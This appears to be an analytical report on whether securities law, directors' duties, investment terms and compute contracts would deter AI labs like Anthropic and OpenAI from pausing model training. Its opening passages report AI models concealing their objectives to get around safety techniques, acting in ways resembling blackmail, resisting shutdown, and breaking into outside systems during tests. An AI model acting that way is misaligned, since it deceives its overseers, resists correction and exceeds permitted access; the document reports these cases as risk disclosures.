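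The statements about Anthropic's own models are more concrete. According to Nolan, the company says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that the company's ability to measure how well a model's aims match what people intended "may decline as a result". Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with hidden aims could weaken the work meant to detect those aims.

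This warning matters for commitments to pause or hold back a model, which mostly rely on the lab's own judgment of the danger. If its tests become less reliable, a lab might sincerely report that no model is dangerous enough to trigger the commitment when one is. Pressure from investors would make that mistake more likely, because managers who hope for a good result have less reason to distrust it.

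Anthropic also says that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic incident. Shareholders can normally lose no more than the value of their shares. If the damage exceeded everything Anthropic owned, the victims or their governments would bear the rest.

### Is the filing candid?

Mills calls Anthropic's prospectus "an unusually candid warning". In it, Anthropic tells prospective investors that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down. It also discloses that four of its models broke into outside systems during security tests.

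Companies disclose serious risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves, though, because they may be sued if a risk they left out comes true. Lansing thinks Anthropic had to acknowledge existential danger in a prospectus. The admission also revealed little new. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already listed satirical risk factors for the company, beginning with the collapse of civilization.

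Mowshowitz considers the same pages an understatement. The filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats misaligned models as a routine engineering problem. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Dario Amodei's own estimates lend this view some support. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is a much stronger statement than the filing's report that others have "concerns".

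The filing is franker than other companies' prospectuses but more muted than Anthropic's own chief executive has been, so Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right. For the question of whether Anthropic could pause, the point about costs matters more than the tone. Investors learned from the S-1 that AI might be catastrophic, but on Mowshowitz's reading they learned much less about how much revenue Anthropic would give up to prevent a catastrophe. Shareholders who don't expect Anthropic to give up revenue will probably resist more when it does.

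Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, makes a different complaint, arguing that the prospectus covers how AI could harm shareholders but leaves out how it could harm everyone else. Chakravorti compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks compiled in a research collaboration with the charity Oxfam. The register includes people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on software. By Chakravorti's comparison, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

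Some of this criticism would apply to any prospectus, since lawmakers designed the document to protect people who buy shares. Several of Chakravorti's examples also involve systems that Anthropic did not make. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti finds that its reports describe effort more than results, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". Without one, the company's fullest account of AI risk covers harm to outsiders mainly where Anthropic might have to pay for it. This almost necessarily leaves out the largest harms, because the company could never pay for them in full.

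### The SpaceX and Google prospectuses

Mills writes that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes in its risk factors. If that is right, SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not go as far when it filed five months earlier. It presented AI to investors largely as an opportunity, as its $28.5 trillion market estimate shows. Some of its AI income comes from competitors. Fried reports that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing when SpaceX filed.

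The two companies also approach the government differently. SpaceX's filing discussed the importance of strong relationships, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic warned that officials' hostility could spread to its customers and partners. Part of the contrast comes from what the companies sell, since rocket companies have long depended on government contracts. Still, a lab that says little about safety gives critics less of a record to hold against it and a government fewer public positions to punish.

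Google's 2004 prospectus is closer in spirit to Anthropic's. It opened with a letter from the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, which had a section headed "Don't Be Evil". They told investors that shareholders would do better in the long run with a company that did good things for the world, "even if we forgo some short term gains". They also warned that new shareholders would have little influence because the founders' shares carried extra votes.

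If Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing correctly, the Google founders' letter was blunter about sacrifice than the filing is. The founders also wrote that Google did not accept payment for its search results and labeled its advertising clearly, a promise any user could check by looking at a results page. Outsiders cannot so easily check whether Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model.

### Does safety sell?

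The best evidence that customers reward a lab for its principles comes from the Pentagon dispute. In the days after Trump's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Many people evidently approved of the company's stand, but they paid nothing to download the app. They were also reacting to a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and might have cared less about a delayed model.

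Business customers say they care about safety. In 2024, the investment firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at US companies. "Security and safety" was the most common reason companies gave for switching to another AI model, at 46%, just ahead of price and performance. That category combines the protection of company data with every other meaning of safety. The survey shows demand for dependable software, but it doesn't show whether buyers would pay more to a lab that might pause development.

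Customer spending suggests that buyers care about the quality of the models. Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers that pay it at least $1 million a year, and Fried describes its shares as a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz attributed this to several disappointing versions of Claude, problems with how Claude Fable retains data, and an impressive competing model from OpenAI. Mowshowitz's reasons did not include complaints that Anthropic had become careless about catastrophic risk.

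Investors have given safety even less attention, at least in public. Fried quotes Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures, who doesn't mention safety in his case for or against the shares. He cites fast growth, high margins and an operating profit as reasons to buy, and computing commitments, contracts that can't be canceled and customers who might leave as reasons not to.

The data firm PitchBook (2026) considered Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation when it scored the company before the S-1 came out. It gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance but thought the filing could change that score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. PitchBook wanted to know whether the founders would have control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. It seems to have treated the company's safety structure mostly as a source of uncertainty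 in valuing the company.

Cuts to its independent safety rating did not visibly hurt Anthropic. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay, tracks the scores that the nonprofit SaferAI gives AI developers for managing risk. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some measurable limits in its safety policy with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. Over that year and the months after it, Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion. Revenue growth explains most of the rise, and the shares might have been worth even more with a better score. But if investors were paying much for safety, the cuts would probably have caused some trouble during a funding round, and there is no sign that they did.

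Safe Superintelligence is the main counterexample, since it had little to offer investors except the promise of safe AI. But its investors may have been paying for Ilya Sutskever's record as a scientist. Current evidence suggests that customers pay for reliability and data security and that a few investors will back a lab that puts safety first, but no one has shown that either group pays extra for a lab's willingness to stop.

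### What a reputation for safety can enforce

If safety does sell, a lab that has built its business on trust has more to lose from an accident than a lab that never mentioned safety. That gives it an incentive to prevent the failures its customers would notice, such as a model deleting a company's files.

The incentive is weaker for dangers that customers can't see. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality a buyer can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. Protection against a rare catastrophe is one such good. A lab that took large risks last year without an accident looks the same to its customers as a lab that took none. Anthropic's own warning covers incidents "whether actual or perceived". If a perceived failure reduces sales as much as a real one, a lab can protect its sales either by preventing failures or by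 concealing them.

In Daniela Amodei's comparison with crash tests, car buyers can rely on the results because independent bodies run the tests and publish comparable scores. AI has some outside testers, but labs still produce much of the evidence about their own models, and SaferAI's grades seem to have had little influence on buyers.

Employees can see much more than customers, and Google's history suggests that they may enforce a public promise when the market doesn't. In 2018, thousands of Google workers signed a letter that cited "Don't Be Evil" and opposed Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that restriction in February 2025, and its executives explained the change by pointing to the global competition for leadership in AI.

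## Whether a statement to investors is legally binding

Suppose a lab tells investors in January that it expects to release a new model in June, then stops work on the model in May because its safety tests went badly. The share price falls by a third. Investors can't win a lawsuit just by showing that the forecast failed, because US securities fraud law covers statements that were false or misleading when made and doesn't oblige a company to meet its forecasts. Judges dismissively use the term "fraud by hindsight" for complaints that treat a bad outcome as proof of an earlier lie.

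Investors have no legal claim against a lab merely because it missed a forecast. To challenge a pause in court, they would have to show that someone had misled them earlier or that the directors had breached a duty to shareholders.

### The two main ways to sue

In either kind of securities suit, the investor must show that the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The Supreme Court ruled in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that when a statement concerns an event that may never happen, courts should weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. A 10% chance that a lab will have to withhold its next model for a year could be material if most of the lab's expected growth depends on that model, while a near-certain delay of two weeks might not be.

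Investors in private rounds mostly sue under Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule that covers any purchase or sale of shares, whether or not the company is listed. They must prove that the company misled them on purpose or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. People who already owned shares and kept them can't sue under the rule. A 1995 federal law also requires investors to set out specific facts that make fraud at least as plausible as an innocent explanation before they can demand the company's internal documents. The SEC can bring its own case without showing that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

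An investor who sued over Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck would fail at almost every step. The deck's forecast of a lasting lead for the top labs looks wrong now, but the investor would need evidence that the founders didn't believe it at the time. The investor would also need to show a loss, and Anthropic's shares have risen greatly since then. Investors in private rounds often sign a statement that they relied only on the contract, not the pitch, which makes such a suit even harder.

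Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter, but it applies only to a registration statement such as an S-1. Buyers don't have to prove intent, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. The company's directors and banks can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care. Courts judge the statement as of the day it took effect, so a later change of plan doesn't make it false.

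Section 11 measures damages from the IPO price. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 and sold them at $63 could claim up to $20 a share, while someone who paid $97 and sold at $85 could claim nothing. If buyers of all 980 million shares lost $20 a share, the total would be $19.6 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued before the filing came out that talking about extinction had until then done Anthropic very little harm, and that doing so in a prospectus would have financial consequences.

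### Forecasts

In 1995, Congress gave companies legal protection for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. But Congress excluded IPOs and companies that don't yet file regular reports with the SEC. Anthropic therefore had no protection for its pitch decks, prospectus or roadshow. Now that it is listed, it can use the protection, so a revenue forecast carries less legal risk on an earnings call in 2027 than it did in the prospectus.

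A company going public has to rely on an older doctrine, developed by judges, that specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. In 1993 a federal appeals court relied on it to rule against people who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The owners had written in the prospectus that they believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but they had also explained in detail why it might not. General warnings that business is risky don't have this effect, which is one reason risk factors run to so many pages.

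### Opinions, silence and self-praise

Labs often introduce their boldest claims with "we believe". The Supreme Court addressed such statements in *Omnicare* (2015). A pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if it leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that would surprise a reasonable investor. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is legal may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer.

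Anthropic would have run into this problem if it had told investors that it thought catastrophe was very unlikely. State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade at above 10%. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company doesn't have to disclose every employee's dissent, and in *Omnicare* the Court gave the example of one junior lawyer whom six senior colleagues had overruled, but it is harder to justify omitting the views of the head of the relevant research team. Anthropic reported only other people's "concerns", which committed it to much less than an estimate of its own would have.

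Companies can often stay silent on a subject. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors complained that an infrastructure company had failed to mention a coming limit on sulfur in shipping fuel, although one of its subsidiaries stored the affected fuel. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, even when another SEC rule required disclosure, but that half-truths do. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who never mentions eating a whole cake, which is silence, and one who admits only to having had dessert, which is a half-truth. Section 11 is stricter here too, because it also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules required in a company's registration statement.

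Courts also dismiss lawsuits over promotional statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. Google's "Don't Be Evil" was never legally binding, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The commitment to AI safety on the cover of Anthropic's S-1 is probably too vague as well. But in a letter in the S-1, the founders say they held back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) quotes this passage in *Berkeley Law professor* as part of Anthropic's pitch. The passage makes a factual claim about what the company did, so someone who bought shares could sue over it if it were untrue.

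Specific safety claims can lead to costly shareholder lawsuits, as they did for the coal company Massey Energy. Massey had told investors that safety came first and had published low injury rates. After an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued, claiming that the figures were false. A federal judge let the case go ahead, and the company that had since bought Massey agreed to settle for $265 million. AI labs also make specific safety claims when they publish test results and describe safeguards, so they could face similar suits after an accident.

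### What directors owe to shareholders

Shareholders could instead argue that directors who ordered a pause had breached their duties. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, so Delaware law defines those duties. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", according to a July 2026 ruling by the state's Court of Chancery that Gadinis quotes.

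Delaware judges rarely second-guess a business decision by informed directors who have no personal stake in it. The directors of an ordinary lab could therefore justify a pause, even an expensive one, on the grounds that an accident would bring lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. Their decision would be harder to defend if they announced that they were giving up profit forever for humanity's sake. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against the controlling shareholders of the classified-ads site Craigslist, who had defended a takeover barrier as a way to protect the site's public-service culture.

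Shareholders can also sue directors for ignoring safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders argued that the board had made no real effort to oversee the safety of its aircraft. The Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Such cases are hard to win because shareholders must show bad faith, but a lab's directors would risk one if they ignored a serious warning about a model.

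Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to put the public first than directors of an ordinary corporation. Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires them to weigh shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Gadinis explained the difference to Ortutay using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' estimate of Twitter's value that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police the public square. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed the effect on public debate as well as the price.

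Gadinis's account slightly overstates how constrained an ordinary board is. Delaware courts have allowed directors to reject a high bid when they sincerely thought the company would be worth more in the long run. Twitter's directors could have refused Musk on those grounds, but not simply because they distrusted him. Similarly, an ordinary lab's directors need a reason connected to the value of the shares to justify a pause, even if another reason matters more to them, while directors of a public benefit corporation can give their real reason.

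The July ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, was the first to test these duties in a change of control. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, had run short of cash. Two of its largest lenders gained control through a financing deal, and shareholders sued the directors who had approved it (Morrison Foerster, 2026). When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that this duty does not apply to a public benefit corporation, because its directors "can and must balance" other interests, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) puts it.

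The shareholders lost under Section 365(b), which protects a public benefit corporation's directors if they were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve their decision. A well-documented pause would almost certainly meet that very low standard. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the judge suggested a stricter form of review might apply to changes of control, but did not work out what it would involve. This is also only one trial court ruling, and judges have few other cases to guide them because publicly traded public benefit corporations are rare. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade among them, and all are much smaller than Anthropic.

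If Anthropic's directors properly discussed a worrying test result and released the model anyway, a shareholder who thought they had neglected humanity would have to meet the same legal standard to challenge that decision. Public benefit status therefore protects a decision to pause but does little to require one. OpenAI's charter is stricter. Under terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, its directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

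### Who may sue over the balance

Only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors over how they balance profit against its public purpose. Someone harmed by a model might sue the company for the injury, but can't ask a court to enforce that purpose. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

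Anthropic's listing made such a suit much easier to bring. Before it, a shareholder needed 2% of the company, worth about $19 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, so only a few of the largest holders could have qualified. After it, $2 million of stock was enough, or about 24,000 shares at the IPO price. A pension fund that wanted faster growth or a group of small investors who wanted more caution could now sue, though Section 365(b) would be an obstacle for both. Outside shareholders need a much larger stake to sue to enforce the agreement behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

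### If a lab pauses after forecasting a launch

If the lab that promised a model for June and stopped in May were a listed company, people who bought shares between January and May could sue under Rule 10b-5 for the fall in price. Their claim would be weak unless they could show that managers knew in January that the model would not be ready. The company would also cite its warnings and the statutory protection for forecasts. Sharma notes that Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use.

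If the forecast had been in the lab's prospectus, buyers could sue under Section 11 without proving intent, but they would still have to show that the forecast was misleading when the prospectus took effect. A suit against the directors for pausing would probably fail in an ordinary company and almost certainly fail in a public benefit corporation.

Managers risk being sued over what they say in the weeks before the announcement. If they see the bad results on May 1, tell analysts on May 5 that the launch is on schedule, and stop work on May 20, people who bought shares after May 5 have a good case. The managers can avoid this by declining to repeat the forecast.

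Even a weak claim costs money to defend against, and companies often settle. The median settlement of a US securities class action in 2024 was about $14 million, according to Cornerstone Research. A lab worth $1.5 trillion would face much larger demands if its share price fell sharply. But a lab with tens of billions of dollars in cash could probably afford to settle a weak case, and the risk of having to do so would be a poor reason to release a dangerous model.

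### If a lab sells shares on a pause policy and then drops it

Suppose a private lab raises $10 billion after telling investors that it will stop training whenever its safeguards fall behind its models, then withdraws the policy a year later. The investors could sue under Rule 10b-5, but they would first have to show that the lab made a false statement. They could do so with internal messages showing that managers had always planned to drop the policy once the money arrived, because a promise that the speaker doesn't intend to keep is a false statement about the speaker's intentions. Without such messages, managers can say that they meant the promise and later changed their minds, which is usually a good defence.

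A lab can protect itself further by saying that its policy may change. Anthropic did this in its amended filing, so investors who bought shares in the IPO would struggle to argue that they thought its Responsible Scaling Policy was fixed.

Investors would have a better case if the lab had said it was following a policy when it wasn't. In 2023 the asset manager DWS agreed to pay the SEC $19 million over its claims that it built environmental and social factors into its investment research, when it had not fully followed its own policies. A lab that advertised a test before every release but skipped some of the tests would be in a similar position.

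Even with good evidence of deceit, investors may have no loss to claim. Dropping a pause policy removes a limit on growth, so the share price might well rise, leaving an investor who bought shares because of the policy with little to recover in damages. The loss would be clearer if customers left in protest, or if the lab had an accident that the policy would have prevented. A shareholder in a public benefit corporation could also argue that the directors failed to balance competing interests properly, but would have to overcome the protection Section 365(b) gives directors. Overall, an investor's claim is weak unless managers lied about their intentions or current practice and the shares then fell.

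### If a lab forecasts growth while its tests show a danger

Suppose a lab about to go public forecasts in its prospectus that its next model will double sales. Three weeks earlier, its own testers found that the model gives substantial help with biological weapons and that none of the lab's safeguards reliably prevents this. Managers have privately agreed not to release the model in its current form.

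Everyone who bought shares in the offering could sue under Section 11, which would be the strongest of the three claims. They wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Under *Omnicare*, a forecast implies that managers have some reasonable basis for it, and the test results contradict that basis. A warning that tests "may" delay a release would do little to protect the company, because the problem had already arisen.

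If the lab were already listed, investors would have to use Rule 10b-5 and prove intent or recklessness, but the test report and the managers' messages would be strong evidence of either. Some courts will protect even a knowingly false forecast if it is accompanied by meaningful warnings. The lab would have trouble showing that its warnings were meaningful, because they omitted the most important test result.

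Managers would have a real defence if they thought they could fix the problem in a month, because safety tests are often ambiguous and engineers sometimes find a safeguard quickly. A court would then look at what the testers had told the managers and whether anyone had given them a realistic date for a fix.

The managers could avoid liability by withdrawing the forecast or disclosing the problem before they sold any shares. Releasing the model would not undo the misleading statement, and it could lead to further claims if someone used the model to cause harm. Under *Macquarie*, a listed lab that had made no forecast and was not selling shares could usually keep quiet about the result without violating Rule 10b-5.

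### Musk v. OpenAI

The most prominent attempt so far to hold a lab to its founding promises came from a donor. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI had to use for its original mission, and that OpenAI broke this trust by building a large for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given the money without conditions. They also said that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself and was now trying to hurt a competitor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

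Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and break up the for-profit company. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to hand over as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust.

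Musk had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach. According to the Daily Journal, he argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits, or that he at least did not know of it before then. OpenAI argued that the time had run out long before, since it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. The judge had twice refused to end the case early because the two sides disagreed about the facts and she wanted a jury to settle them.

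The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise, or whether Musk's gifts had created an enforceable one. "The whole thing ended on a calendar," the lawyer James Rubinowitz said in Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Musk's lawyers plan to appeal, but Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult. Many of Musk's other claims are still pending.

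The verdict is therefore weak evidence on whether early promises bind a lab. It is also of little use for predicting investors' cases, because donors to a charity rely on different law and don't expect a return. But the timing problem could easily come up again, because labs tend to change their commitments in small steps, and someone who waits to see whether a change is serious may sue too late. Under securities law, investors must bring a Rule 10b-5 suit within two years of discovering the facts and no more than five years after the violation, and a Section 11 suit within three years of the offering.

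### How much of the pressure is legal

Neither US securities law nor Delaware's rules on directors' duties forbids a lab from pausing, and a public benefit corporation can admit that it is pausing at its shareholders' expense. Managers take a real legal risk if they keep repeating a growth forecast after their own tests have undermined it. They take less risk if they advertise a safety policy they don't intend to keep, because the people most harmed when they break it may be outsiders who can't sue, while shareholders may gain.

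Fear of a lawsuit could still delay a pause in training. Lawyers may want several days to decide what the company must announce, and managers may hope that a second test will make an announcement unnecessary. But while the legal risk is a reason for managers to be careful about what they tell investors, it gives them hardly any reason to keep training a model they believe is dangerous.

A signed contract, by contrast, can be enforced in court. Elon Musk tried to back out of his agreement to buy Twitter in July 2022, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. He did so that October, at the agreed price of $44 billion.

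## Investment terms and computing contracts that make a pause costly

OpenAI's investors have twice included a deadline in their investment terms. In October 2024 they put $6.6 billion into the company at a valuation of $157 billion, while a nonprofit still controlled it and investors' profits were capped. According to The New York Times, the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. Lenders, unlike shareholders, have a right to be repaid, so a missed deadline could have left a loss-making company owing $6.6 billion.

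SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, gave OpenAI a shorter deadline to restructure when it led a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year, the round would have shrunk to $20 billion.

OpenAI finished restructuring on October 28, 2025, two months early. It had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business became a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls, and ordinary shares replaced the capped ones. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment in December, and the 2024 investment never turned into debt.

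Neither deadline concerned models, so OpenAI could have stopped training for much of 2025 and still received the money if it finished the legal work on time. But the investors used conditional funding to remove the profit cap, which OpenAI had created to protect its mission from commercial pressure. They had less success in removing the nonprofit's control, which state officials defended, but they still provided the money.

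A later condition may depend more directly on the technology. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of it depended on conditions that the companies didn't spell out. The Information reported that these could include a stock market listing, now put off to 2027, or the achievement of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the report is right, a long pause in training could delay the $35 billion.

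### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft's original agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, let Microsoft use and sell OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so in principle it could have kept the most powerful systems from the company's largest investor.

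OpenAI and Microsoft have made it harder for OpenAI to declare that it has reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under a further revision in April 2026, OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress.

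OpenAI lost a clause that would have let it stop sharing its technology and revenue with Microsoft once it reached AGI, the point its charter treats as the most dangerous. But the clause also had a drawback for safety, because it gave OpenAI a financial reason to reach AGI quickly or announce it early. None of the published terms, old or new, obliges OpenAI to train a new model by a certain date. The promise to buy $250 billion of computing matters more for a pause, since OpenAI will have to pay for the capacity even if it needs less of it.

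### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to buy

Anthropic's compute commitments are several times larger than everything it has raised from investors. Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion came from the October version of the S-1, which left the total blank. The total had reached $900.9 billion by the November 10 amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for computing and related infrastructure. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects payments to total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

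The yearly bill rises steeply. If the $451.6 billion includes the first 12 months, about $381 billion falls in the three and a quarter years that follow, an average of about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were running at about $68 billion a year.

How much money a pause would save depends on the contracts' exit terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the latest minimum payments to the three big cloud companies, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic could get out of its main contracts.

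| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
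| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after minimum terms that end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference. Switching off a training run would therefore save it money under those contracts only if it was already spending more than the minimum. Anthropic also has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chipmaker Broadcom, and it expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. Its table of commitments excludes that estimate, so the $900.9 billion may be too low.

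The SpaceX contract is the easiest to leave. Under the terms SpaceX first disclosed in May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The companies have since expanded the deal, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, when it should have all the capacity. Giving notice would save nothing during a 90-day pause, because Anthropic would still owe about $9.3 billion for the notice period. If the pause lasted longer, ending the contract could save about $37 billion a year.

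Using that exit creates a safety problem, because if Anthropic paused training and gave up its chips to save money, SpaceX could use them to train a competing model. SpaceX states in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it is training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity. SpaceX can also give notice to end the contract. PitchBook estimated in June that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, and the contract has more than doubled since then.

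Less is known about OpenAI's contracts, because its draft S-1 is still confidential. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion in September, while Deutscher cited more than $665 billion. These totals are rough. In the same comparison, Parekh put Anthropic's commitments at $517 billion, and two months later Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion. New deals explain part of that gap, but the two figures may also cover different commitments.

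### Why Anthropic needs its sales to grow

A lab has to order computing capacity years before it knows how many customers it will have. It may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or be unable to pay if it orders too much. Dario Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short.

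Anthropic cannot pay for its computing contracts out of its present sales. It tells investors that to meet these commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It also expects its growth rate to decline over time.

Anthropic's customers have committed to buy much less from it than it has committed to spend on computing. Businesses that pay by use brought in about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and in June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales yet to deliver. That figure understates its likely revenue, since most customers will presumably keep buying, but if they stopped, Anthropic would still owe most of its computing payments.

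Long computing contracts have worked well for Anthropic while its sales were rising. Zinner notes that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of its revenue a year later, because sales grew much faster than the cost of the capacity it had already ordered. If sales fell, the contracts would hurt Anthropic because it would still owe the same amount.

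If a training pause only slowed Anthropic's growth, sales might stay above the pessimistic (10th-percentile) forecast, and the plan would still work. But sales could fall well below that forecast if the pause lasted long enough for customers to move to better models elsewhere. Managers can't tell in advance how long a safety problem will take to solve, so they can't be sure which outcome a pause would lead to.

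### When an investor is also a supplier

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own part of Anthropic, sell it computing and offer Claude to their own cloud customers. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) shows that all three also develop competing models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). A partner unhappy about a pause could therefore put pressure on Anthropic in several ways.

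Some of the partners' future funding depends directly on growth. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, but it can delay money tied to Anthropic's revenue targets. Anthropic says it has always beaten those targets, and by the end of June it had not drawn any of the funding. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, which Anthropic can draw in $5 billion steps as it reaches milestones for computing capacity.

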